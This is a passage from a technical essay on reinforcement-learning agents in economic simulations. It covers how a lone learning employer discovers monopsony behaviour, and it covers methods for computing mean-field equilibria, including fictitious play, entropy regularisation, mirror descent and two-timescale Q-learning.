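| Output | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.952 |
| Wage | 0.830 | 0.709 | 0.695 |
| Wage bill | 0.803 | 0.627 | 0.646 |
| Vacancy costs | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Profit per quarter | 0.168 | 0.291 | 0.304 |

The cap matters because $q$ is a probability, but its formula gives values above 1 when tightness is below about 0.285. In these figures, the benefit also falls with the wage. If the benefit stays at its benchmark level, profit in the capped case is 0.265, still well above 0.168.

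We also solved the naive problem exactly. The most profitable steady state has a tightness of about 0.11 with the cap and 0.04 without it. The reported 0.1 fits the capped version, so the program seems to have found nearly the best policy for the simulated problem. That problem is the one faced by a *monopsonist*, here an employer that is the only buyer of labour in the market.

### Why posting fewer vacancies pays

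To explain the result, Chen and Zhang differentiate the firm's steady-state profit with respect to vacancies, allowing tightness to respond. The hiring condition becomes

$$f'(l) - w - w'(l)\,l = \frac{c + l\,\dfrac{\partial w}{\partial\theta}\,\dfrac{\partial\theta}{\partial v}}{\dfrac{q}{\lambda} + \dfrac{v}{\lambda}\,\dfrac{dq}{d\theta}\,\dfrac{\partial\theta}{\partial v}} .$$

For a small firm, $\partial\theta/\partial v$ is zero and both additional terms vanish. For the naive agent the derivative is positive, and both terms make hiring less attractive. The term in the numerator is the higher wage that every existing worker receives when the market tightens. The term in the denominator is negative because the firm's vacancies compete with one another for the same unemployed workers.

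The size of these terms explains why the outcome is so far from the benchmark. Suppose the naive agent is at a tightness of 0.78 and considers posting slightly more vacancies this quarter. Each additional vacancy costs it 0.268 to post and 4.76 in higher wages for its existing staff, almost eighteen times as much. Vacancies bring in 0.55 new workers on average, but an additional one adds only 0.22 because it makes the others harder to fill. One more hire therefore immediately costs the agent about 23, compared with 0.49 for a firm that has no influence over tightness.

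The paper's introduction describes over-hiring to depress wages as a danger. The first term of the wage rule gives firms a reason to hire more, but the benchmark already includes that incentive. Compared with the benchmark, the naive agent gains control over the third term, and it uses that control to hire less.

None of this would happen to an employer of ordinary size, because a firm with a thousandth of the workforce would raise its own wage bill by about 0.005 per additional vacancy, less than 2% of the posting cost.

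### Holding tightness fixed during training

The first correction prevents the program from changing tightness during training. Chen and Zhang start from a guess $\theta^{(0)}$ and train the program in an environment where both the wage rule and the filling probability use that fixed value. They then simulate a population of firms that all follow the learned policy, compute the resulting tightness, and use it as the next guess. They repeat this until the computed tightness matches the guess used in training.

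The result is a *mean-field equilibrium*, in which the policy is optimal given the market-wide quantity and that quantity results from the policy. Within each round the program faces an ordinary MDP, so the single-agent theory applies. That theory does not guarantee that the successive guesses converge, which depends on how strongly the policy responds to tightness.

The second correction changes the vacancy cost. Chen and Zhang argue that a learner with a discount factor accounts for jobs ending but not for the interest the firm could have earned on the money it spends on vacancies. They therefore multiply the cost in the reward by $1 + r/\lambda$. With $r = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0144$, this raises the cost from 0.268 to 0.454.

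With both corrections, tightness fluctuated around the theoretical value. Chen and Zhang also ran *ablations*, experiments that leave out one component at a time. Tightness stayed far below the theoretical value with only the cost correction and came out too high with only the fixed-tightness correction. Chen and Zhang conclude that a simulation needs both.

### Does discounting leave out the cost of capital?

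The first correction follows directly from the economic model, but the second does not hold up when we derive the hiring condition for a discounted learner. At fixed tightness, the value $J(l)$ of a firm with workforce $l$ satisfies

$$J(l_t) = \max_{v_t}\Big\{ f(l_t) - w(l_t)\,l_t - c\,v_t + \frac{1}{1+r}\,J(l_{t+1}) \Big\} .$$

This is the Bellman equation for a learner with discount factor $1/(1+r)$ and the ordinary vacancy cost. The firm posts vacancies until the cost of one more equals the discounted value of the workers it brings:

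$$c = q(\theta)\,\frac{J'(l_{t+1})}{1+r} .$$

A worker is worth this quarter's contribution to profit, which we can call $S = f'(l) - w - w'(l)\,l$, plus the discounted value of still having that worker next quarter:

$$J'(l_t) = S + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{J'(l_{t+1})}{1+r} .$$

In a steady state, $J'$ is the same in both quarters. The second equation then gives $J'/(1+r) = S/(r+\lambda)$, and substituting this into the first gives $S = (r+\lambda)\,c/q$, which is the benchmark condition with the interest rate included. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations* (2025), which uses the same labour-market model, derives the same condition from the same two equations.

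Chen and Zhang instead get $\lambda c/q$ for the learner because they differentiate steady-state profit. This compares two firms, one of which has always had a slightly larger workforce. The larger firm pays $\lambda c/q$ more each quarter to replace the workers who leave. The comparison omits the $c/q$ that a firm must spend to grow from one size to the other. Interest on that outlay is $rc/q$ a quarter, which is the term missing from their result. A learner that maximises discounted profit starts from its current workforce and has to pay the outlay before it earns anything from the new workers, so its optimal policy already reflects the interest cost.

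Raising the vacancy cost to 0.454 therefore counts interest twice. We can compare the reported outcomes with the tightness that exact optimisation would produce, again by our own calculation:

| Simulation | Reported tightness | Tightness with exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | about 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Cost correction only | far below the benchmark | 0.11 |
| Fixed tightness only | above the benchmark | 0.78 |
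| Both corrections | around the benchmark | 0.75 |

The first two rows agree with the paper, but the third does not, because a price-taking learner with the ordinary cost should reproduce the benchmark. Even a learner that ignored interest altogether would reach only 0.80, so the bias would be small if it existed.

The ablation's result must then have another cause, and imprecise training is a plausible one. The firm's profit hardly changes near the optimum. At a tightness of 0.78, a firm that keeps employment at 0.975 instead of 0.967 loses about 0.000003 a quarter, or 0.002% of its profit. The critic would have to be extremely accurate to detect this loss. But the same error reduces unemployment from 0.033 to 0.025 and raises the tightness computed from the policy to 1.03. An equal error in the other direction lowers tightness to 0.63. These two values average 0.83, so even errors that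 cancel out in employment push average tightness above the benchmark.

This would also explain why the second correction appeared to help. A higher vacancy cost discourages hiring whatever caused the excess, so it can offset a training error unrelated to interest.

An exact dynamic-programming solution at fixed tightness would settle the matter. With tightness held at 0.78, the firm's problem has one state variable and no randomness, so value iteration on a fine grid would solve it quickly. By the hiring condition, the solution should keep employment near 0.97 with the ordinary cost and near 0.90 with the corrected one. Training the program with tightness fixed at the same value would then show how far the learned policies are from the exact ones. If the program with the ordinary cost employs too many workers in this test, the error comes from the training.

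A simpler error can also arise when the agent's discount factor doesn't match the model's interest rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations* sets the quarterly interest rate to 0.004 but trains its agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 0.01. The agent's effective cost of hiring is therefore a third higher than that of the firm it represents. Setting the discount factor to $1/(1+r)$ corrects this without changing the vacancy cost.

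### Two problems with the same ingredients

Mathematicians who study large populations distinguish the two problems in Chen and Zhang's experiment. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2020) describes both using a policy $\pi$ and a mean field $\mu$, the distribution of states in the population. Let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be the payoff from following $\pi$ when the field is $\mu$, and let $\mu^{\pi}$ be the field that results if everyone follows $\pi$.

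In a *mean-field game*, each agent takes the population's long-run behaviour as given. It maximises $J(\pi;\mu)$ with $\mu$ held fixed, and the solution must also satisfy $\mu = \mu^{\pi}$. In *mean-field control*, a planner maximises $J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})$, so the field changes with every policy the planner considers. The planner could choose the equilibrium policy and earn the equilibrium payoff, so the best control payoff is at least as high. The naive agent's profit of 0.291 against 0.168 is an example of such a gain, which is not a sign of better learning.

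Angiuli and colleagues describe the control solution as a social optimum, which it is for the population whose payoffs enter $J$. In the labour market, $J$ contains only the firms' profits, so the control solution is the best outcome for a cartel of employers, while workers face lower wages and more than three times the unemployment.

A modeller can switch between the two problems unintentionally. Angiuli and colleagues show that a single Q-learning algorithm can find either solution, depending on the ratio of the learning rates for the estimated field and the Q-table. If the field changes slowly compared with the Q-table, the agent in effect optimises against a fixed field and approaches the game equilibrium. If the field changes faster, it tracks each change in policy and the agent approaches the control solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Infinite Horizon Mean Field Problems in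 Continuous Spaces* (2023) extends this to actor-critic algorithms, where the outcome depends on whether the field updates slower or faster than both networks. The naive labour-market simulation is an extreme case of a fast field, because tightness responds within the same quarter.

In some simulators, a single setting determines what the agent takes as given. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026) models households that trade electricity at a price that depends on what they all buy and sell. The simulator trains each household's policy by differentiating the household's cost with respect to the policy's parameters. In strategic mode, the derivative includes the effect of the household's actions on the price. In price-taking mode, the simulator computes the price the same way but treats it as a constant when differentiating. Running both modes on the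 same market directly measures the value of market power.

This device works only for learners that differentiate through the simulator. Q-learning and DDPG learn from recorded rewards, and if the agent's action moved the price when the data were generated, the rewards already include that effect. For these learners, the simulation itself has to hold the aggregate fixed.

### When to allow market power

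What the agent should take as given depends on how much of the market one real participant controls. If the agent stands for one of many small participants, it should take prices as given. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, for example, models a continuum of households, so no household can affect the price of a bond by saving more.

Agents can take a price as given and still expect it to vary. In that model's competitive equilibrium, households take as given the whole path of the bond price, including its response to economic shocks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations* holds labour-market tightness fixed within each training run even though productivity varies. It reports that employment responds to a productivity shock about 25 times as strongly as in a conventional solution, and attributes the difference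 to learning. Part of the difference may come from the fixed tightness. In equilibrium, higher productivity leads all firms to post more vacancies, which raises wages and makes vacancies harder to fill. An agent trained at constant tightness never encounters these effects and may hire too much in a boom.

If one company employs most of a town's workers, the naive simulation is the better model, because holding tightness fixed would remove the company's influence on the market, which the modeller needs to study. The choice of model can reverse a policy conclusion. In a competitive labour market, a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment. A monopsonist, by contrast, holds back hiring to keep wages low, and a moderate minimum wage can raise employment by removing that reason to hold back. A researcher who trains a lone agent without noticing its influence could mistake the monopsony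 result for a finding about competitive markets.

Other researchers include market power in what they study. *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simulated economy whose firms follow rules of thumb, and replaces some of those firms with learners that maximise profit. When the learners share one Q-function, they settle into market power, predatory pricing or near-perfect competition, depending on how competitive the market is and how many of the firms are learners. When each learner has its own Q-function, they split into groups with different strategies, and market power is higher overall.

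*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind, describes the strategies in more detail. With very little competition, learning firms charge high prices and produce little, because customers have nowhere else to go. With more competition but few learners, they produce large quantities and undercut the firms that follow rules of thumb. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Labor Market Simulations*, Chen and Zhang (2025) likewise found that learning employers' strategies vary with the degree of competition, with large effects on unemployment and wages. Forcing these agents to be price-takers would have ruled out most of these outcomes.

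Many real markets lie in between. Suppose a hospital employs 30% of a region's nurses. A simulation can add its vacancies to those of the other employers, so that it moves tightness only in proportion to its share. With the parameters above, one more vacancy would raise the hospital's own wage bill by about 1.4, roughly five times the posting cost. If the other employers are small, the modeller can treat them as price-takers and recompute their vacancies as the hospital changes its policy. If two or three other hospitals employ most of the remaining nurses, each also has a reason to hold back hiring, and the modeller needs to include several learners with market power.

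## Computing a consistent market with a mean-field fixed point

Holding an aggregate fixed gives a small participant an ordinary MDP, but the modeller still has to find the right value for the aggregate. Chen and Zhang trained a policy against a guessed tightness, used the tightness that policy produced as the next guess, and repeated the process. A modeller can use the same loop for any market of many small participants, but in some markets the guesses swing further from equilibrium every round, and in others they alternate forever between two wrong values.

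### Optimality and consistency

The loop searches for a mean-field equilibrium. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines introduced the theory behind it in 2006, and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions did so independently in 2007. Economists had been modelling markets with a continuum of traders since the 1960s. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues point out in *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) that the newer theory can replace the continuum with one representative agent and the distribution of the others, provided the participants are alike and each reacts only to that distribution.

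Let $\mu_t(s)$ be the share of the population in state $s$ at date $t$. The field $\mu$ is the whole sequence of these distributions. Rewards $r(s,a,\mu_t)$ and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)$ may depend on it, for instance because the price of apples depends on how many farms have apples in store. (If the price depends on what agents do and not only on their states, the field has to record states and actions jointly.) When everyone follows a policy $\pi$, the population moves according to

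$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

As before, $\mu^{\pi}$ is the field this produces, and $J(\pi;\mu)$ is the payoff of one agent who follows $\pi$ when the field is $\mu$. A mean-field equilibrium is a pair $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ with

$$J(\pi^*;\mu^*) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi;\mu^*) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^* = \mu^{\pi^*}.$$

The first condition is optimality, and the second is equilibrium consistency. The agent maximizes over $\pi$ alone, with $\mu^*$ held fixed, which makes it a price-taker.

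A modeller also has to decide whether the field may change over time. Studying long-run unemployment requires a single distribution that reproduces itself, while studying the recovery from a recession requires the whole path of distributions. Along a path, the agent's rewards and transitions differ from date to date, but the agent knows the path in advance, so adding the date to the state makes the environment stationary again.

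*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists in games with finitely many states, actions and dates, assuming only that rewards and transitions vary continuously with the field. The equilibrium policy may have to randomise, which causes much of the difficulty in computing it.

### The basic procedure

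1. Guess a field $\mu$.
2. Hold it fixed and solve the resulting MDP, by value iteration or by training a program.
3. Compute the field that results if everyone follows the solution, either with the formula above or by simulating many agents.
4. If the new field matches the guess, stop. Otherwise make it the new guess and return to step 2.

One round turns a field $\mu$ into another field, $\Gamma(\mu)$, and an equilibrium is a field that $\Gamma$ leaves unchanged. Suppose that changing the field by a distance $d$ changes the optimal policy by at most $c_1 d$, and that changing the policy by $d$ changes the resulting field by at most $c_2 d$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are called Lipschitz constants. If $c_1c_2 < 1$, $\Gamma$ shrinks the distance between any two fields by at least a fixed factor, as the Bellman operator does with value functions. $\Gamma$ then has exactly one equilibrium, and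 repeating the round converges to it from any starting guess.

The growers who expected last season's price were following this procedure without knowing it, and they failed because their product was 1.2. Chen and Zhang's labour market is far worse. By our own calculation from their parameters, with the unemployment benefit held at its benchmark level, exact optimisation gives:

| Guessed tightness | Unemployment under the firm's best policy | Resulting tightness |
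|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.8% | 1.43 |
| 0.78 | 3.3% | 0.78 |
| 0.79 | 4.7% | 0.54 |

A guess that is 0.01 too high leads to a tightness of 0.54, at which the firm would like to employ more people than there are. Unemployment is so low in this market that a small change in employment changes the number of people looking for work by a large proportion. Very close to the equilibrium, the error in the result is about 35 times the error in the guess, with the opposite sign.

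As with the growers, the remedy is to move the guess only part of the way toward the new value. By the cobweb market formula, the step must be smaller than $2/(1+35)$, or about 5.6% of the gap. Chen and Zhang nevertheless reported that tightness stayed near the benchmark. Incomplete training may have damped their loop, since a program that has only partly adjusted to a new guess reacts less than an exact optimiser would.

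### Why picking the best action makes the field jump

Many simulations give agents a short list of actions and let them pick the best one. Cui and Koeppl proved that contraction then fails except in the trivial case where $\Gamma$ is constant. If the rule in step 2 can return only finitely many policies, a non-constant $\Gamma$ is not Lipschitz, so it cannot satisfy the contraction condition $c_1c_2 < 1$.

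Finitely many policies produce finitely many fields, so as the guess varies smoothly, the resulting field can only stay the same or jump to another. Splitting ties evenly between equally good actions does not change this, because it still leaves finitely many policies.

Cui and Koeppl illustrate this with a crowding game. A large number of agents start in the centre and go either left or right, like coffee stalls choosing between two squares. Each agent then receives a penalty equal to the share of agents on its side. If 60% go left, the penalty for going right is only 0.4, so everyone's best response is to go right. Once everyone is on the right, the best response is to go left, and the procedure alternates between the two forever, with all agents moving to the side they expect to be empty.

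In the only stable outcome, half the agents choose each option. Agents are then indifferent between the two, so each can choose at random with equal probabilities. A rule that splits ties evenly would stay at this point if it started exactly there, but the slightest error would start the alternation.

The procedure can still work in finite games where agents strictly prefer their equilibrium actions. A small error in the field then leaves the best response unchanged, so the next round reaches the equilibrium exactly. The procedure fails when an equilibrium requires agents to be indifferent between actions, as it does wherever identical firms enter a market until entry is no longer profitable. When actions are continuous, as with crates or vacancies, best responses can vary smoothly and the theorem does not apply. Replacing the continuous choice with a grid of ten vacancy levels makes best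 responses jump again.

### Entropy regularisation

The jumps disappear if agents respond gradually to differences in payoff. Cui and Koeppl start from a prior policy $q$, which gives every action some probability, and choose

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{q(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}}{\sum_{a'} q(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\eta}}$$

where $Q$ is the table of action values for the current field. The number $\eta$ is the *temperature*. When it is high, agents stay close to the prior whatever the payoffs. As it falls toward zero, they come to choose the best action almost every time. In one version of the method, each agent also pays a penalty of $\eta\log(\pi/q)$ for departing from the prior, and this policy is then exactly optimal. In the other, agents follow the formula using ordinary Q-values. For a single choice the two coincide.

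If rewards and transitions depend smoothly on the field, the procedure always converges above some temperature, but to a biased answer. The bias does not appear in the symmetric crowding game, because an even split is both the equilibrium and the obvious prior. Cui and Koeppl therefore tested a version with the cost on the right doubled. If a share $x$ goes left, the costs are $x$ on the left and $2(1-x)$ on the right, which are equal at $x = 2/3$.

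With an even prior, the procedure becomes

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-3x)/\eta}} .$$

The slope of this function is never steeper than $3/(4\eta)$, so a temperature $\eta$ above 0.75 guarantees convergence. Cui and Koeppl's general bound gives 1, and in their runs the procedure converged at temperatures above about 0.7. At 0.75 it settles with 58% of agents on the left. Agents on the right then lose 0.83 and those on the left lose 0.58, so agents on the right could do better. Lower temperatures would reduce this bias but bring back the alternation.

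A lower temperature works if the guess also moves only part of the way each round. At $\eta = 0.1$ the biased solution is 65%, close to the true 67%, and a nearby guess converges to it if each step covers less than a quarter of the gap.

Cui and Koeppl found another way to reduce the bias, which they call prior descent. Once the procedure has converged, its solution becomes the new prior and the procedure starts again. In the crowding game with $\eta = 1$, the successive solutions are 57%, 61%, 63% and 65%. The solutions stop changing only when the policy equals its own prior, which by the formula above requires both sides to have the same cost. The final solution is therefore the exact equilibrium, even though the temperature never falls.

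This worked less smoothly in a larger test, an epidemic in which agents decide each day whether to go out or keep their distance. Infection lowers an agent's reward by 1 a day, distancing lowers it by 0.5, and the risk of going out rises with the share of people infected. In the best result with an even prior, an agent could still gain 0.281 over the 50 days by switching to a best response. Prior descent reduced that gain to 0.068, but only when the temperature rose from one restart to the next.

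Prior descent also adds an outer loop around a procedure that already solves an MDP in every round. Cui and Koeppl did not attempt it with neural networks because it would take too much computation. In their largest problem, which models a taxi fleet and has about $2^{27}$ states, no temperature gave both convergence and a good policy. Nearly every state requires one specific action, so a uniform prior is a very poor starting point.

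### Fictitious play

An older repair, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951 for games with few players, lets agents respond to the average of everything that has happened so far. If $\bar\mu_k$ is the average of the first $k$ fields,

$$\bar\mu_{k+1} = \bar\mu_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\big(\Gamma(\bar\mu_k) - \bar\mu_k\big).$$

In the crowding game with the doubled cost, everyone still goes to the same side in each round. They go left when the average share on the left is below two thirds and right when it is above, so the average approaches the equilibrium. After $k$ rounds, the error is at most about $1/k$.

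The policy from the last round is therefore useless, and the modeller has to report an average policy. In a problem with several states, the average at each state must weight past policies according to how many agents each one brought there. Otherwise the average policy does not produce the average field. This weighting is easy when policies are stored in tables, but with neural networks the modeller has to keep every past network or train another to imitate the mixture.

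In Cui and Koeppl's tests, averaging both fields and policies solved the crowding game but not a modified rock-paper-scissors or the epidemic. Averaging only the policies also solved rock-paper-scissors. In the two harder problems, fictitious play gave better results when combined with entropy regularisation than alone. These experiments averaged policies without the weights just described. This makes no difference in the simpler games, which have only one real decision, but it means the epidemic does not properly test the method.

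### Online mirror descent

Laurière and colleagues divide the methods for computing equilibria into two families. The procedures so far compute a best response in every round. The other family only evaluates the current policy and then improves it a little. *Online mirror descent* belongs to the second. It keeps a running score $y$ for each action in each state and updates it in three steps:

1. Compute the field $\mu^{\pi_k}$ that the current policy produces.
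2. Compute $Q_k(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards, with that field held fixed.
3. Set $y_{k+1}(s,a) = y_k(s,a) + \tau\,Q_k(s,a)$ and choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{y_{k+1}(s,a)}$.

The last step multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{\tau Q_k(s,a)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the regularised formula with the previous policy as the prior and a temperature of $1/\tau$. Mirror descent changes the prior every round, whereas prior descent changes it only after a whole inner loop.

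The table shows our calculations of the share of agents going left in the crowding game with the doubled cost. All four methods start from an even split, with $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$.

| Round | Best response | Regularised | Fictitious play (average) | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
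| 4 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Limit | none | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mirror descent does best here, and the policy itself converges, so it doesn't need to be averaged. Evaluating a policy also takes less computation than finding a best response. But the modeller has to choose $\tau$, and in this game the method doesn't converge if $\tau$ is above 3. With neural networks, the score is a sum of all past Q-functions, which the modeller has to store or compress into one network.

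### When the repairs work

Convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent replace contraction with a condition called *monotonicity*. Suppose that the field affects rewards only through a term $\bar r(s,\mu)$, which depends on where an agent is and where everyone else is. The game is monotone if, for any two distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

$$\sum_s \big(\mu(s)-\mu'(s)\big)\big(\bar r(s,\mu)-\bar r(s,\mu')\big) \le 0 .$$

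In words, states tend to become less rewarding as more agents move into them. In the crowding game with the doubled cost, the sum is $-3(x-x')^2$, which is negative whenever the two distributions differ.

If the sum is always negative in this way, and the field does not affect transitions, the equilibrium field is unique. Suppose that $(\pi,\mu)$ and $(\pi',\mu')$ are both equilibria. Neither policy can be improved on against its own field, so

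$$J(\pi;\mu) - J(\pi';\mu) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi';\mu') - J(\pi;\mu') \ge 0 .$$

When we add these inequalities, all terms that do not depend on the field cancel, leaving the monotonicity sum, added up over all dates, on the left. This total cannot be negative, so the two fields must be the same.

Monotonicity suits many markets in which sellers compete, because extra supply lowers the price. The growers' market satisfies it however strongly growers react to the price, which is why averaging converges there even when the basic procedure diverges. The condition fails where participants gain from doing what others do, as speculators can when buying pushes up the price. Cui and Koeppl give the example of a herd that can settle on any of several hunting grounds, each an equilibrium. Laurière and colleagues note that without monotonicity, fictitious play may lead only to a correlated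 or coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee.

The usual proofs do not cover the labour market, for a different reason. The uniqueness argument assumes that the mean field does not affect transition probabilities, but labour market tightness changes one of them, the probability of filling a vacancy.

Even in a monotone game, the standard convergence results for both methods assume continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps, and those for mirror descent also require strict monotonicity. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the monotonicity sum is exactly zero, and mirror descent with any fixed step size spirals away from the equilibrium. Regularisation doesn't require monotonicity, but it guarantees convergence only at temperatures that may be too high to be useful.

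### Learning the values and the field together

All these methods solve or evaluate an MDP in every round, which is expensive when the solver is a learning program. The two-timescale Q-learning algorithm of Angiuli and colleagues instead updates the Q-table and the field at the same time. It does not simulate a population. A single agent moves through the states, and after each move the estimated field shifts toward the state the agent has reached:

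$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu_k + \rho^{\mu}_k\,(\delta_{s_{k+1}} - \mu_k).$$

Here $\delta_{s}$ is the distribution with all its weight on state $s$. The Q-table follows the ordinary Q-learning rule with its own step size $\rho^Q_k$, using the current estimate of the field to compute rewards and transitions.

If $\rho^{\mu}_k/\rho^Q_k$ shrinks to zero, the Q-table stays close to the optimal values for the current field, while the field drifts toward the distribution that the corresponding policy produces. The process can stop changing only where both mean-field conditions hold. It is a version of the basic procedure with very small steps, and if the field's step size is $1/k$, it closely resembles fictitious play.

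With the opposite ratio, the field adjusts fully to each policy before the Q-table changes much. This is meant to make the agent judge each action as a planner would, taking into account how the field would change if everyone took it.

Angiuli and colleagues tested both cases on a problem with a known solution. Agents move along a line and pay for moving fast. They also pay

$$0.25\,(x-1.5m)^2 + 0.5\,(x-0.6)^2 + 5m^2 ,$$

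where $x$ is an agent's position and $m$ is the average position of the population. No individual can affect $m$, so a price-taking agent ignores the last term. Its best long-run position is $0.4 + 0.5m$. Consistency requires this to equal $m$, which gives $m = 0.8$. A planner who moves everyone together also counts the last term, which is by far the largest, and chooses $m \approx 0.054$.

The step sizes were $1/(1+n)^{\omega}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes for the field update and the number of visits to a state-action pair for the Q-table update. A larger $\omega$ means slower learning.

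| Exponent for Q-table | Exponent for field | Solution approached | Average position in that solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.85 | equilibrium | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | cooperative optimum | 0.054 |

After 80,000 episodes, the learned policies and distributions were close to the theoretical ones in both cases. The cooperative run was noisier, and averaging over the last 10,000 episodes improved the results.

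The equilibrium part of this test was easy because each round of the basic procedure would turn $m$ into $0.4 + 0.5m$, halving the error. The test therefore does not show that the algorithm can handle a market like the crowding game or the labour market.

### Why one field is not enough for the cooperative solution

The cooperative half has a deeper problem. The algorithm rests when neither the field nor the Q-table tends to change, and this condition does not depend on the step sizes. With a single estimated field, the slow and fast versions therefore have the same resting points, which are equilibria.

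Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms*, dealt with this while proving convergence. Their cooperative algorithm keeps a separate field for every pair of state and action. The field for $(s,a)$ is the one that would result if everyone took action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise followed the current policy, so the Q-value of that pair includes the effect of a collective change. This approach uses two algorithms instead of one, and the cooperative version needs much more computation. With 100 states and 10 actions, it has to track 1,000 fields, each with its own simulated agent.

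The learning rate may explain why the original version came close to the cooperative solution with only one field. With an exponent of 0.15, each update after 80,000 episodes still moves the field 18% of the way toward the agent's own position, and the algorithm computes the cost after this move. The agent's position thus affects the average used to compute its cost, which gives it some of the planner's influence. Such a fast field is therefore unsuitable for modelling price-taking behaviour.

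The 2024 paper tests the new algorithms on a market-like problem with two states. An agent in state 1 incurs a cost of 1, and every agent incurs a cost of 5 times the share of agents in state 0. Agents can choose to stay or move, but their choice fails 1% of the time. In equilibrium, 99% of agents are in state 0 to avoid the private cost, and the average cost is 4.96. In the cooperative solution, 99% are in state 1 and the average cost is 1.04. Both algorithms found the right distribution for several choices of exponents. This example is also easy for the basic procedure because the agents' best response doesn't depend on the field, so one round is enough.

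The convergence theorem has demanding conditions. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step, the field may affect transitions only weakly, and agents must choose by a smooth rule like the one with a temperature. Most importantly, Angiuli and colleagues assume that the slower of the two processes has a single resting point to which it always returns. They can derive this from the other conditions only if the choice rule is smooth enough, which again introduces a bias. For a sharper rule, the modeller has to verify the assumption in each model.

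In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) take a different approach to the cooperative problem by making the population distribution part of the state. A planner who observes the distribution and chooses a policy for everyone faces an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning applies without a second learning rate. The difficulty is the number of possible distributions, which is already 92,378 with ten states and each share rounded to the nearest tenth. The approach also does not extend directly to equilibria, in which nobody optimises over the distribution.

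### What the cooperative solution means in a market

When $J$ contains only sellers' profits, the cooperative solution is a cartel, as it was for the employers in the labour market. Laurière and colleagues describe a common measure of inefficiency, the *price of anarchy*, which compares the best cooperative payoff with the equilibrium payoff. If the payoffs leave out buyers, this measure can make competition look wasteful even when it gives buyers and sellers more in total. In the cobweb market, competing growers earned 12.4 together and the lone program that planted for all of them earned 17.6, a ratio of 1.42. Buyers also gain the difference between what the crates are worth to them and what they pay. With this gain included, the total is 27.3 under competition and 23.9 under the cartel. A modeller who wants the welfare optimum has to add the buyers' gain to $J$, and in this market the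 cooperative solution is then the competitive equilibrium.

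## How many agents make price-taking accurate

A mean-field equilibrium is exact only for infinitely many agents. In a real market with $N$ participants, each one moves the price slightly and randomness does not fully average out. To judge the approximation, a modeller can give all $N$ agents the policy from the infinite market and measure its *exploitability*, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep the policy. If the exploitability is small, the policy is nearly a Nash equilibrium of the real market.

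An agent's influence on the price quickly becomes unimportant as the number of agents grows. Suppose equal growers share the fields of the cobweb market and each plants the price-taking amount. We calculate that a grower who allowed for its effect on the price would earn 16% more with two growers in the market, 1.2% more with ten and 0.014% more with a hundred. The gain shrinks faster than the grower's influence because a small change in planting hardly affects profit near the best quantity.

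That example contains no randomness, but in most models chance partly determines agents' states. A proof in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) separates the effect of one agent's deviation, which shifts the population by an amount of order $1/N$, from the effect of chance in the other agents' states, which shifts it by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. If each agent is equally likely to be in either of two states, the share in one state typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points with 100 agents and by 0.05 points with a million. In a large market chance is therefore the bigger source of error, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on whether these chance differences fade or grow.

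### When chance differences fade

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out explicit error bounds. Let $\mu_h$ be the distribution of the infinite population in period $h$, and $\hat\mu_h$ that of $N$ agents who follow the same policy. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one period can multiply the difference between two populations under the same policy. Then

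$$\mathbb E\|\hat\mu_{h+1}-\mu_{h+1}\| \;\le\; L\;\mathbb E\|\hat\mu_h-\mu_h\| + \frac{c}{\sqrt N},$$

where $c$ depends on the number of states. The first term carries over the old error and the second adds this period's luck. Over a horizon of $H$ periods, exploitability is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}.$$

The factor $H^2$ arises because an error in the population affects an agent's rewards in every period and also its later chances of reaching each state. If $L$ is below 1, the bound grows like $H^2$. If $L=1$, the fraction becomes $H$ and the bound grows like $H^3$. If $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

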